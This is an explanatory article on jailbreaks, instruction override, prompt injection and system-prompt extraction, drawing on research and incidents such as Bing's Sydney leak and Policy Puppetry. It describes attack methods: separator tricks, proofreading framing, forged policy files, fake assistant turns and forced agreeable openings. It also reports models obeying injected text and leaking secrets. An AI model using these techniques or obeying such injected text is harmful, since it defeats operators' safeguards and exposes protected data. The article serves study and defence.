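# Jailbreaks that override system instructions and extract training data from language models

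## What is a jailbreak, and what can it expose?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model act against the rules its developer or operator gave it. Language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that generate text. Developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for malware or weapon designs, and operators, the businesses that build products on the models, add their own rules. According to Deutschlandfunk, the German public radio broadcaster, the word "jailbreak" first meant removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a computer or phone, most famously so that an Apple device would accept software from outside Apple's store.

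A successful jailbreak can make a model give a forbidden answer or expose text that somebody wanted to withhold, such as the operator's hidden instructions, another person's documents, or a passage from a book in the training data. Text that the model has made up can look the same to the user, so telling these apart requires some understanding of where a model's words come from.

### From base model to chatbot

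Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Data Security in Large Language Models*, describe the usual pipeline. Developers gather web pages, code repositories and public datasets, remove duplicates and low-quality material, and split the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pre-training then adjusts the model's parameters, typically billions of numbers, so that the model predicts each token from the ones before it. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training pushes down the quantity

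$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model assigns to the token that really came next. The sum is small when the model puts high probability on exactly what the document contains. For most text, general patterns of language and fact get it there. For some passages the parameters end up storing the wording itself, and this storage is called memorisation.

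Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, since both occur on the web. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that developers turn a base model into a chatbot by training it further on data laid out as sequences of messages. Safety training, the part that matters most for jailbreaks, teaches the model to act as an assistant and to refuse certain requests. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare candidate answers and training raises the probability of the kind they prefer. Developers put a lot of work into this and related stages, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent gains in capability to techniques they apply after initial training.

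Safety training makes a refusal the likely continuation in certain circumstances, but a different input can make another continuation more likely. The training doesn't store a set of rules in the model that a program could look up. The technology journalist Eva Wolfangel, quoted by Deutschlandfunk, contrasts language models with classical software, which follows fixed if-then rules.

### One conversation, as the model receives it

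When a company puts a language model into a product, it usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. Anthropic, which develops Claude, is unusual in publishing some of its own. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, its web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with one, to give Claude current information, such as the names of new products, and to encourage certain behaviour. Programmers who use Claude through its API, the interface for software, do not get the updates to that prompt and can write their own.

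In a harmless example from Hugging Face's guide, an operator has instructed a chatbot to talk like a pirate, and a user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model receives the instruction and then the question as a single sequence of tokens. Markers show where the system's turn and the user's turn each begin and end, and a final marker opens the assistant's turn. The model then continues the sequence, as it did in pre-training, by explaining in pirate speech that helicopters are not food.

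The scheme of markers is called the chat template, a convention that each model learns in training. Two models built on the same base can use different templates. Hugging Face warns that performance drops drastically with the wrong markers. If the last marker is missing, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The markers affect what the model predicts quite strongly, but they are still tokens in the same sequence as the text they are supposed to separate.

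The row of text is messier in real products. Anthropic sometimes appends its own reminders to the end of a user's message, for instance to keep the model to its instructions in a long conversation. A user can type text in the same place and make it look like a notice from Anthropic. As a defence, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published system prompt for one of its models, adds more text to the row, including an instruction to treat such passages with caution and an assurance that genuine reminders never loosen the model's restrictions.

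### The layers of protection

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) distinguishes safeguards in the model from safeguards in the system around it. Safety training is a model-level safeguard, while the system prompt, filters and access controls are system-level safeguards.

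A system prompt can repeat rules that a model has already learned in safety training. The one for Claude Opus 5 forbids technical help with weapons however the user frames the request, including as fiction, simulation or document editing. The repetition seems to help. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5, the safety instructions in the app's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests compared with the API without any system prompt, both in single exchanges and in longer conversations.

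Filters are separate AI systems, usually called classifiers, that inspect a model's inputs, outputs, or both. For Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking skills, Anthropic trained classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four classes, from clearly prohibited to clearly benign. It set the boundary so that they also block some harmless requests, a band it calls the safety margin. When Fable's safeguards are triggered, Opus 5 answers the user instead. Anthropic says this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average. The company also restricts access to some capabilities and monitors use after the fact.

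An attacker who wants a forbidden answer from a production model, which a company offers through an app or interface, may have to get past all of these defenses. Someone who downloads and runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, has to get past only the safety training. Results from open-weight models therefore can't be assumed to hold for production models without further testing.

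### Jailbreak, instruction override and prompt injection

Definitions of a jailbreak differ in scope. Anthropic's covers unusual ways of prompting a model so that it bypasses its safeguards. Kumari's *Explained*, an article in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, describes a jailbreak as an attempt to make a model ignore its developers' safety rules, which would include failed attempts. The broader definition at the start of this section requires success and also covers the operator's rules. Under that definition, persuading a shop's AI assistant to discuss politics against the shop's instructions is a jailbreak, though a trivial one.

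"Instruction override" is a narrower term than "jailbreak" and means that the model follows later text instead of its system prompt. Many jailbreaks are not overrides. For example, if a user wraps a forbidden request in a short story and gets the answer, the model may have broken a rule it learned in safety training, with no system prompt present.

Jailbreaking is most often confused with prompt injection. Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, complained that people kept using the term to mean jailbreaking. He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces these definitions. Willison does not count an attack as prompt injection unless trusted and untrusted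 text have been joined.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, imagines a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in their CV that instructs the model to approve it. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system, because the model receives the line in the same sequence of tokens as the recruiter's instruction and may act on it. Security people call this indirect prompt injection. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also recognises direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the instructions into the chat box. This usage overlaps with the other two terms, so it is cleaner to keep "prompt injection" for instructions hidden in material the model was only meant to process.

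| Case | Jailbreak | Instruction override | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets a forbidden answer by wrapping the request in a story | Yes | No, if the rule came from safety training | No |
| A user talks a shop's chatbot out of the shop's instructions | Yes | Yes | Only in the wide, "direct" sense |
| A hidden line in a CV wins the candidate a high score | Yes in the broad sense; no for Willison, since no safety filter fails | Yes | Yes |

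None of these labels measures how severe an incident is. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, that adds up four factors: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. If the first factor is zero, the whole score is zero. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. It would have been serious if a jailbroken model had found the flaw before anyone else, but finding it today gives an attacker nothing because every scanner detects it. Kumari reports that the Frontier Model Forum has since issued a first version of a framework with four similar factors.

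This kind of scale works better for hacking than for training text that a model recites. Reciting a widely sold novel gives an attacker no new capability, but the publisher may still object.

### Where exposed text comes from

A jailbreak that gets a model to give instructions for malware doesn't necessarily expose any particular document, because the model can compose the answer from general knowledge. When a jailbreak appears to expose specific text, that text has one of four origins.

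Some of the text a jailbreak can expose is in the context, the tokens the model is processing at that moment. This includes the system prompt, any documents the user or operator has supplied, and earlier messages. The model only has to copy this text to leak it, and the operator can verify a leak by comparing it with the original. How much a leak matters depends on what the operator put in the context. Anthropic does not try to stop people from extracting Claude's system prompt, and points out that it publishes these prompts itself. Leaking a customer's file from a support bot's context would be more serious.

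Memorised text comes from the model's parameters, where pre-training stored its wording, so nobody has to supply the document. Confirming a leak means finding the original and ruling out that it was in the context. A system prompt can tell the model not to reproduce such text. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the published prompts for Claude Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 and found a long new section against reproducing lyrics, poems or passages from books, even a last line or a chorus. Works first published before 1929 are exempt. The section does not prove that the model could recite any given song, but if it can, overriding that section would be a way of extracting training data. Extraction does not always require an override, because a base model has no such rule and may recite a passage when given only the beginning.

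A third source of exposed data is the tools a model can use. Operators connect models to search engines, mailboxes and databases, and many use retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and inserts them into the context. Chen and colleagues cite work in which users extracted the contents of private document stores through manipulated queries. The operator's access controls determine which records a tool can fetch into the context, and therefore how much a manipulated model can reveal. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. A model with no tools has no connected database to leak, and Kumari notes that a successful jailbreak does not automatically mean that anyone has hacked a company or stolen its data.

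Finally, the model may have made up the text. A language model produces likely continuations whether or not an original exists, so it can invent a convincing phone number, contract clause or system prompt. Chen and colleagues trace such hallucinations partly to noisy or incomplete training data. Because models can hallucinate this way, a fluent, specific, confident answer is weak evidence of a leak.

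Willison ran into this difficulty with Fable 5.1. He asked the model about a tool for ending abusive conversations, which its published prompt no longer mentions, and got back detailed rules for using it. When he asked where the rules came from, he got the answer that they were in additional blocks of instructions after the published part. He concluded that Anthropic leaves crucial portions unpublished. He is right in general, since Anthropic acknowledges that it publishes one version of the core prompt, for some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use other versions. The exact wording of the rules is less certain because it rests on the model's output, and a plausible imitation would not have been hard to produce, given that the earlier prompt for Fable 5 contained a similar rule. The same doubt applies to a text of about 120,000 characters that an activist known as Pliny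 the Liberator released as Fable 5's system prompt. Deutschlandfunk reports that Anthropic issued a denial but does not specify what the company denied.

### Why a leaked system prompt is not training data

The system prompt for Claude Opus 5 is an unusually clean example because it contains news. The version dated 9 November 2026 gives the end of May 2026 as the date past which the model's knowledge is unreliable, but it also includes a notice about two other Anthropic models. The company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, suspended access on 12 June because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms the dates of the suspension and the return. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that, by Anthropic's account, the government was worried about a possible jailbreak of Fable 5. According to the notice, these events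 happened after the model's training data ends, so the model has no other source for them.

Suppose a user persuades Opus 5 to print the notice word for word. The output would look like a memorized news article, but the model must have copied it from the context, because the notice describes events that happened after the training data ended. If the user sent the same request through the API with no system prompt or search tool, the model would have nothing to copy and could at best make something up. A leak of the entire system prompt would reveal Anthropic's instructions to the model but none of its training data.

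The dates show where the text came from only because the events are so recent. If the notice had quoted a famous speech from 1940, the same words might well have been in both the context and the parameters, and the output alone could not have shown which one the model used. Anthropic's prompts are also on the open web, where developers gather training data, so if a later model recited this prompt with nothing in its context, the text would be extracted training data.

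## Why can a user's text override the system's instructions?

A language model processes the operator's instructions and the user's message as one sequence of tokens, and no component inside it checks who is allowed to give which instructions. Models often follow the system prompt over the user's message, but only because training made that the likely continuation, as it did with refusals. A user's text can change which continuation is likely.

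### A learned habit

An operating system stops a program without the right privileges from reading protected memory, however cleverly the program is written. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, argues that language models have no such notion of privilege. It likens this to running every instruction in "kernel mode", the state in which a program may do anything.

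The chat template's markers only indicate where a message came from, and training determines how the model uses that information. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes two ways models learn to prioritize messages by source. Developers deliberately train them to put the system's and the user's instructions above text returned by tools. Ordinary training data reinforces this, because much of it now consists of recorded conversations in which the assistant obeys the system prompt. The learned behavior works on inputs that resemble the training conversations, so attackers look for inputs that differ from them.

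A harmless example is a system prompt that requires at least ten sentences and a user who asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than five. The model writes one token at a time and computes the probabilities for each from all the preceding text, including both instructions. The opening sentences suit either instruction. After the fourth, the user's instruction makes the reply more likely to end while the system's makes it less likely, and the outcome depends on which influence is stronger at that point. No separate step determines beforehand which instruction takes priority. Eva Wolfangel similarly told Deutschlandfunk that the maker's rules and the user's input are both text to the chatbot, which has to weigh up each time which seems more plausible or more important.

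Several features of a user's text can help it override the system's instructions. One is recency, since in most conversations a reply answers the latest message. Another is specificity, because the operator writes the system prompt before knowing what users will ask, while the user can refer to the exact task. Text that looks like an official instruction can also help, because it resembles the text the model was trained to obey. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments support some better than others.

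### The first overrides

GPT-3, OpenAI's main model before ChatGPT, took its input as a single block of text, so an application built on it joined its own instructions to whatever the user typed. Preamble found that this made classification tasks vulnerable and told OpenAI privately on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. That September, Willison published an example with a translation task. The passage to translate contained an order to print a joke word followed by a copy of the whole prompt, and GPT-3 printed the word and then began to repeat the developer's instruction. He pointed out that a carefully written prompt could be the secret behind a start-up's product.

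In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) measured how often such attacks worked by testing short handwritten inputs against 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page. In goal hijacking, the attacker tries to make the model print a chosen string instead of performing its intended task. In prompt leaking, the attacker tries to make it print the application's instructions. With the best settings, they hijacked the goal in 58.6% of attempts and leaked the prompt in 23.6%.

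The success rates depended on details that would make no difference to a real permission system. Adding a row of separator characters before the attack raised the hijacking rate from 43.6% to as much as 58.6%, perhaps because the row looked like a boundary between two documents. Asking the model directly to print its instructions worked only 2.9% of the time, but framing the request as proofreading raised the rate to 23.6%. This fits the idea that models follow a specific task on a specific text more readily than a bare command, though the experiment was not designed to test specificity.

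The newest of the five GPT-3 models was the easiest to hijack, with attacks succeeding 58.6% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the weakest model. Other things being equal, a model that follows instructions better will also follow an attacker's instructions better. Perez and Ribeiro therefore suggest on their project page that vulnerability might grow with capability. Five models from one family are weak evidence for this, and later tests found no steady trend in either direction.

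In February 2023, the weakness appeared in a Microsoft product with a large audience, the new Bing chatbot. Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, asked it about the text that came before his message and got it to reveal its confidential instructions and its code name, Sydney. OECD's *Bing Chatbot Exposes Confidential Instructions After Prompt Injection Attack* (2023) lists the episode as an AI incident. Willison (2023) quoted some of the rules Liu obtained, including one that told Sydney to decline any request for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent". Neowin's *The new Bing chatbot is tricked into revealing its code name Sydney* (2023) reports that the chatbot replied that it could not ignore its previous instructions, and then quoted from them. This sequence makes more sense if the chatbot was continuing text than if it was enforcing a rule, because one sentence of refusal makes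 further refusal more likely but does not guarantee it.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

The main remedy is to strengthen the model's habit of putting the system's instructions first. Wallace and colleagues proposed an instruction hierarchy in which the system message has the highest privilege, followed by the user's message and then text from tools such as a web browser. The model should follow lower-level instructions that fit the higher ones, which they call aligned, so that users can still ask it for things. It should disregard instructions that conflict with the higher ones or have nothing to do with them, which they call misaligned. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish if a user asks, but disregard an order to sell a car for a dollar.

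They built training examples of both kinds. For aligned instructions, they had a language model split a composite request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts: write a poem, use Spanish, use 20 lines. They then placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy. The target answer was the one the model would give if the full request were in the system message, so training rewarded the model for combining instructions from several levels.

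For misaligned instructions, the training target was the answer the model would have given if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. In one example, the system message is an instruction to list the main verbs in some sentences, and the user writes that the model is now a greeting bot and must output only a greeting. The target is "are, output", the verbs in the user's text. When the model couldn't sensibly ignore the instruction, the target was a refusal. For web pages, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a second model to plant instructions in search results, rewarding it when it confused the first model. The target was then the answer the first model gave without the planted instructions.

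They handled requests for the system prompt similarly. The model should refuse an explicit request for the prompt's wording, or for a password inside it, but answer a basic question, such as whether the chatbot has a browser. In some training examples, the user asked about the very first message of the chat, and the model was trained to reply that this was the first message. That reply is false whenever there is a system prompt, so a denial from a model with this training is poor evidence that no such prompt exists.

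Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version that had the same training without them. Robustness rose on all their main tests, by up to 63%, with the largest gain in defence against system-prompt extraction. It also rose by up to 34% on kinds of attack deliberately left out of training, including password extraction and instructions planted in the output of non-browser tools. General ability stayed about the same. They also tried writing the hierarchy into the system prompt instead of training the model on it, but this protected the model much less.

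The training also made the model refuse more harmless requests on two tests, one with innocent questions about the system prompt and the other with permitted requests that looked like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues had designed both tests to be hard and expected little effect in ordinary use. They also expected that powerful attacks would still succeed.

One gain is hard to attribute to the hierarchy: resistance to jailbreaks improved even though the training set contained none. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had internalised the ranking. But they put the jailbreaks in the system message, which already had the highest rank, so ranking the system above the user couldn't have helped. A more general tendency to refuse text that looks like an attack would explain both the improvement and the extra refusals of harmless requests that look like jailbreaks.

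*IH-Benchmark* (2026), a test of how models handle conflicting instructions, counts injections, prompt extraction and jailbreaks as failures of the instruction hierarchy when the resulting behaviour conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. As Wallace and colleagues note, many jailbreaks don't conflict with any earlier instruction, so even a perfect ranking of messages would not stop those.

### How well the ranking holds

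Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested six models on conflicts simple enough for a program to score the answers. They combined 100 everyday writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible requirements, such as English against French or capitals against lower case, and assigned each requirement to the system in one case and the user in another. They ran the resulting 1,200 cases in both a plain version and one with richer, more realistic wording. For each reply, they recorded whether it met only the system's requirement, only the user's, or neither.

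| Model | Followed a single requirement, no conflict (plain wording) | Followed the system's requirement in a conflict (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 45.8% |

The first column shows that the models could do what the system message asked. Larger models did not do much better, and GPT-4o did slightly worse than its smaller version. Adding a sentence to the system message telling the model that it must always follow the requirement raised GPT-4o's score on the plain prompts to 63.8%, its best result.

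Geng and colleagues also put both requirements in the user's message, without ranking them, to see what the models would do by default. All six models tended to write in lower case, use more sentences, and leave out keywords. These defaults often decided the conflict regardless of which requirement was ranked higher. An operator who asks for something the model tends to do anyway may therefore overestimate the system prompt's authority. Safety instructions in a system prompt helped in Anthropic's tests of Opus 5, perhaps partly because they repeat what safety training already taught.

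The models seldom mentioned the contradiction. Llama 3.1 70B mentioned it most often, in about a fifth of its replies, and GPT-4o did so in 12%. When GPT-4o mentioned it, it almost never followed only the user's requirement, which Geng and colleagues think is probably a result of hierarchy training. But more than half of those replies met neither requirement.

These models date from 2024, and a conflict over capital letters is very different from a request for help with a weapon. Users may even be better off when their preference about length overrides the system prompt. But an operator who can't rely on the system prompt to control capital letters has little reason to rely on it to protect a secret, so the results are still relevant to security.

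A system message differs from a user's message in three ways: it comes first, it carries a privileged marker, and it usually reads like a policy. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated these differences by keeping the wording of each instruction fixed while changing only its place, its marker or its text label. They used Claude Opus 5 to write 1,080 scenarios for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, and collected nearly 1.9 million scored replies from 14 open-weight models. They tested most of the models with step-by-step reasoning both on and off, for a total of 26 configurations.

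Models often followed the later of two conflicting instructions when each had its own message, but usually followed the first when both were in the same message. Within one message, they followed the first instruction 72% to 95% of the time. Across separate messages, they followed the first 23% to 63% of the time, and followed the later one more often in 16 of the 26 configurations. Qwen 3, a family of models from Alibaba, followed the later of two messages from users, tools or saved notes in 69% to 89% of conflicts.

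The marker gave less protection than one would expect. When an operator's line at the start conflicted with a later line, every configuration of Qwen 3 and its successor Qwen 3.5 followed the later line in most cases. Models in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, usually followed the operator's line when they acted at all. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow the system first, then the developer, then the user, so this difference fits the idea that models learn priority in training. But in tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, all 26 configurations followed the operator's line less often, by 6 to 49 percentage points, when it had its genuine marker than when the same text came first in an ordinary user message with a label.

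Laddha and colleagues also asked whether each source has a stable amount of authority. If it had, one could give source $i$ a strength $w_i$ and predict the chance that its instruction wins in any set $S$ of competing sources:

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in S} w_j}$$

This is Luce's choice axiom, a standard model of choice. The researchers estimated strengths from conflicts between two sources, then used them, together with position, to predict conflicts among three or five. Including the strengths improved the predictions for both gpt-oss models and for 10 of 14 Qwen 3.5 configurations, but for only 3 of 10 Qwen 3 configurations. Including whether an instruction came before or after the line stating the task improved the predictions for every configuration. Most tests in this literature set one system message against one user message, so it may be hard to predict from them how an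 agent will behave when its context contains many sources.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon et al., 2026) reports a smaller experiment that also found differences between models. Marking an instruction as the system's made some of the eight models more likely to follow it, made others less likely, and made no difference in the rest. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, the marker increased compliance more in larger models. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, and the researchers could predict which side it would follow from its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Shifting those activations in a suitable direction raised obedience to the system from 13% to 53%. This suggests that the model resolves the conflict internally in a way that others could adjust. However, the causal test covered only one model and four conflicts, and the signal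 predicts which side the model will follow without indicating which it should.

Developers and researchers have kept adding training to help models resolve conflicts between instructions. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) lists several newer datasets and methods that do this through reasoning or reinforcement learning, including IH-Challenge and VerIH. Its survey suggests that models are unlikely to follow a hierarchy robustly without extra training, and that stating the ranking in the prompt often does little. Laddha and colleagues found something similar when they tested numbered priorities. Reasoning helped the Qwen models follow the priorities, but none of the 14 models kept even two levels in order 95% of the time.

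Newer work has found gaps in what the training covers. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), existing datasets lack cases in which two whole tasks compete, as they do when an application is hijacked, and current models handle these cases poorly. The paper's comparison data instead has constraints conflicting with each other or with a goal. The paper supplies 9,544 training pairs of the missing kind. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), published methods stop at three or four levels and treat all violations as equally bad. Its own method trains five levels and penalises a violation more when the overridden instruction is at a higher level. The idea comes from older computer security, where a "no write up" rule stops a less trusted process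 from altering more trusted data. A language model learns the rule only as a pattern in its training examples, so the analogy describes what the designers want more than what the model guarantees.

### Text that imitates authority

Models learn which text to prioritize from how privileged text looks, so an attacker can copy that look. Laddha and colleagues cite studies of models' internal activations, which found that models represented injected text as coming from the role it imitated. They also cite ChatInject, in which researchers formatted a tool's output as turns of a conversation and more of their attacks succeeded. The better a model has learned to obey privileged text, the more an attacker gains from a convincing forgery, unless the training also covers forgeries. *When Context Gets Root* therefore treats correct labelling as a security requirement, because the model gives a passage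 more influence once the surrounding software has tagged it as privileged.

The imitation can work without copying the template's markers. In another experiment that Laddha and colleagues describe, models answered trivia questions accompanied by a note that supported a wrong answer and was presented as coming from a verified source. These notes caused seven of eight models to change 45% to 88% of the answers they had previously got right.

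In April 2025 the security company HiddenLayer publicised an attack of this kind called Policy Puppetry. The Hacker News describes it as malicious instructions written to look like a policy file in XML, INI or JSON, which programmers use to store settings. Training data presumably contains huge numbers of such files, and in most of them the values determine how a program behaves. According to SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack*, the attack is meant to make the model interpret the prompt as a policy, which leads it to override its instructions and safety training.

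In *Universal Bypass Discovery*, HiddenLayer's own account of the technique, Sestito (2025) claims that it works on nearly all major models of the time, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7, and can also leak system prompts. She calls it the first universal technique to succeed since developers adopted the instruction hierarchy. The claim needs some caution because her article gives no success rates and recommends the company's monitoring product as the remedy. The technique also uses role-play, so even a high success rate would not show how much the policy format contributed. Her argument that the vulnerability is hard to fix is more persuasive, because the association between that format and obedience comes from the training data, and retraining a model to ignore one version of the format may leave others working.

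The Hacker News reports on a related attack, the Context Compliance Attack, in which the attacker inserts a made-up assistant reply into the conversation history. The reply offers more information on a sensitive topic, and the model then continues as if it had made the offer. A marker in the sequence can label a turn as the assistant's, but it does not prove that the model wrote it.

### Separating instructions from data inside the model

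A more ambitious approach is to build the distinction into the model's design. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, begin by defining what separation would mean. They treat a model $g$ as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take an instruction $s$, some data $d$, and a short probe $x$ that is itself an instruction. The separation score compares the model's outputs when the probe sits on either side of the boundary:

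$$\text{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)}\, D\big(g(s + x,\, d),\; g(s,\, x + d)\big)$$

$D$ measures how different two distributions of outputs are, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many examples. A model that separates its two inputs well should carry out the probe in the first case and process it as text in the second, so the outputs should differ and the score should be high. If a model simply joins its two inputs together, it receives $s + x + d$ both times, so the outputs are identical and the score is zero, however capable the model is. GPT-3 applications that joined a developer's prompt to a user's text worked this way. Chat models receive markers at the boundary between the inputs, so they can score above zero to the extent that they have learned to use those markers.

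Markers appear only at the edges of a message, so the model has to carry information about the message's source to every token in between. Two designs attach that information to each token instead. A model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Instructional Segment Embedding, which *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* describes, adds another learned set of numbers for the token's source (system, user or data), so the same word enters the model in a slightly different form for each source.

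*ASIDE* (2025) gives instruction tokens and data tokens separate representations from the first layer on. It keeps one vocabulary and places the two kinds of token in different regions of the same embedding space. Learning two embeddings for every token would also separate them, but it would double the size of the embedding layer and require large amounts of training text labelled as instruction or data, and text from the web doesn't have those labels. ASIDE's method can convert existing models without retraining them from scratch.

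An attacker who can only write text can't change the role that such a design assigns to that text, so forged markers and policy files are less effective. The protection still depends on the software that assigns the roles. If an application puts a retrieved web page in the instruction channel, any attacker's text on the page gets a genuine privileged embedding. The embedding is also only an input that the later layers have to learn to use, and nothing prevents them from acting on a sentence in the data channel that looks enough like a command.

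Separating instructions from data also works better for some products than others. It suits a translation service, where all of the user's text is material to translate. In an ordinary chat, the user's message consists of instructions, most of which the operator wants the model to follow. Wallace and colleagues make this point about earlier work that trained models to ignore every instruction in the user's message. A general assistant needs a ranking of several sources of instructions, so separate embeddings can mark where a sentence came from but can't determine whether the model should obey it.

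### How to check a leaked system prompt

When Kevin Liu published Sydney's rules, outsiders had no direct way to tell whether they were real. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* warned that the chatbot might have hallucinated them all, or that they might be out of date. Liu thought a date in the text looked strange, but observed that the chatbot kept reciting similar wording. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed on 14 February 2023 that the prompt was genuine, according to an Ars Technica report in the AI Incident Database. The company described the rules as "part of an evolving list of controls", according to BGR.

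Operators often have little reason to confirm a leak, so researchers have looked for other ways to verify one. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) examined 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms. Its researchers asked developers for confirmation when they could find contact details. In other cases, two researchers read the logs independently, and both had to judge that the prompt had leaked. This guards against a careless reading, but both readers could still be fooled by a convincing prompt that the model made up, because neither had seen the original.

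Repetition is another test of whether an extraction succeeded. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (2024) describes a classifier that estimates this by comparing an attempt with others on the same prompt. If several differently worded requests produce the same long text, that is good evidence of a stable source, since the details of invented text would probably vary. The source could still be a memorised document or a generic pattern for system prompts, rather than the actual system prompt.

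*Just Ask* (2026) checked its extractions against outside evidence. The text extracted from xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had a semantic similarity of 0.89 to the Grok system prompt that xAI has published, and it included the right policy tags and product information. For Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the researchers compared their results with prompts that others had recovered by taking apart the software package. The paper concludes that consistency identifies genuine prompts. Two products are a small sample for that conclusion, and a good paraphrase would also score well on semantic similarity, which measures closeness of meaning. The paper's third check, that the extracted prompts have the structure typical of system prompts, is weaker still because an invented prompt would have that structure too.

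A tester who has the original prompt must still decide how much of it has to appear in a reply to count as a leak. Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, count an approximate success at 90% of the prompt's tokens. In one of their examples, GPT-4 turned a short classification prompt into a numbered list, leaking all of its tokens. In another, the model only asked for the missing text, but its reply still shared 22% of the prompt's tokens because any two passages on the same subject have words in common. Wallace and colleagues used a lower threshold, more than half of the prompt's distinct words. Leak rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. This includes the 2025 finding by Ogundoyin and colleagues, reported in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT with a user's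 own instructions) were vulnerable.

Planting a secret avoids the argument about thresholds. The tester writes a password into the system prompt, tells the model not to reveal it, and counts how often it appears in the output. Wallace and colleagues did this with attacks from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. A random string would be safer, because a model might have seen the game's passwords in training. The method measures how well a system protects secrets, but only the person who wrote the prompt can use it, so it couldn't have confirmed that Sydney's rules were authentic.

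## Which jailbreaks do people write by hand, and what does each exploit?

Most handwritten jailbreaks target the refusals a model learned in safety training, not the operator's system prompt. Writing one takes little technical skill. People have gotten forbidden answers by assigning the model a character, disguising the request, working up to it gradually, or showing the model a long, made-up transcript of its own answers.

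Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *Jailbroken* that safety training fails in two ways, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. They built attacks from each idea and tested them. Much of the later research starts from this explanation.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm. These goals usually agree. A jailbreak that exploits competing objectives makes them conflict, so that refusing would go against what the model learned about following instructions or continuing text.

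In one such attack, the user tells the model to begin its answer by agreeing enthusiastically. That instruction is harmless, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions. After such an opening, a refusal is an unlikely continuation, because people seldom agree warmly and then decline in the next sentence. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 22% of 32 harmful requests under this attack, 6% when a simple greeting replaced the agreement, and 3% when they asked plainly. Another attack, which set rules against the usual wording of refusals, succeeded 25% of the time, while a version with those rules reversed never succeeded. The difference between 22% and 6% is only seven answers against two, but in both comparisons the attack succeeded more often than the altered version.

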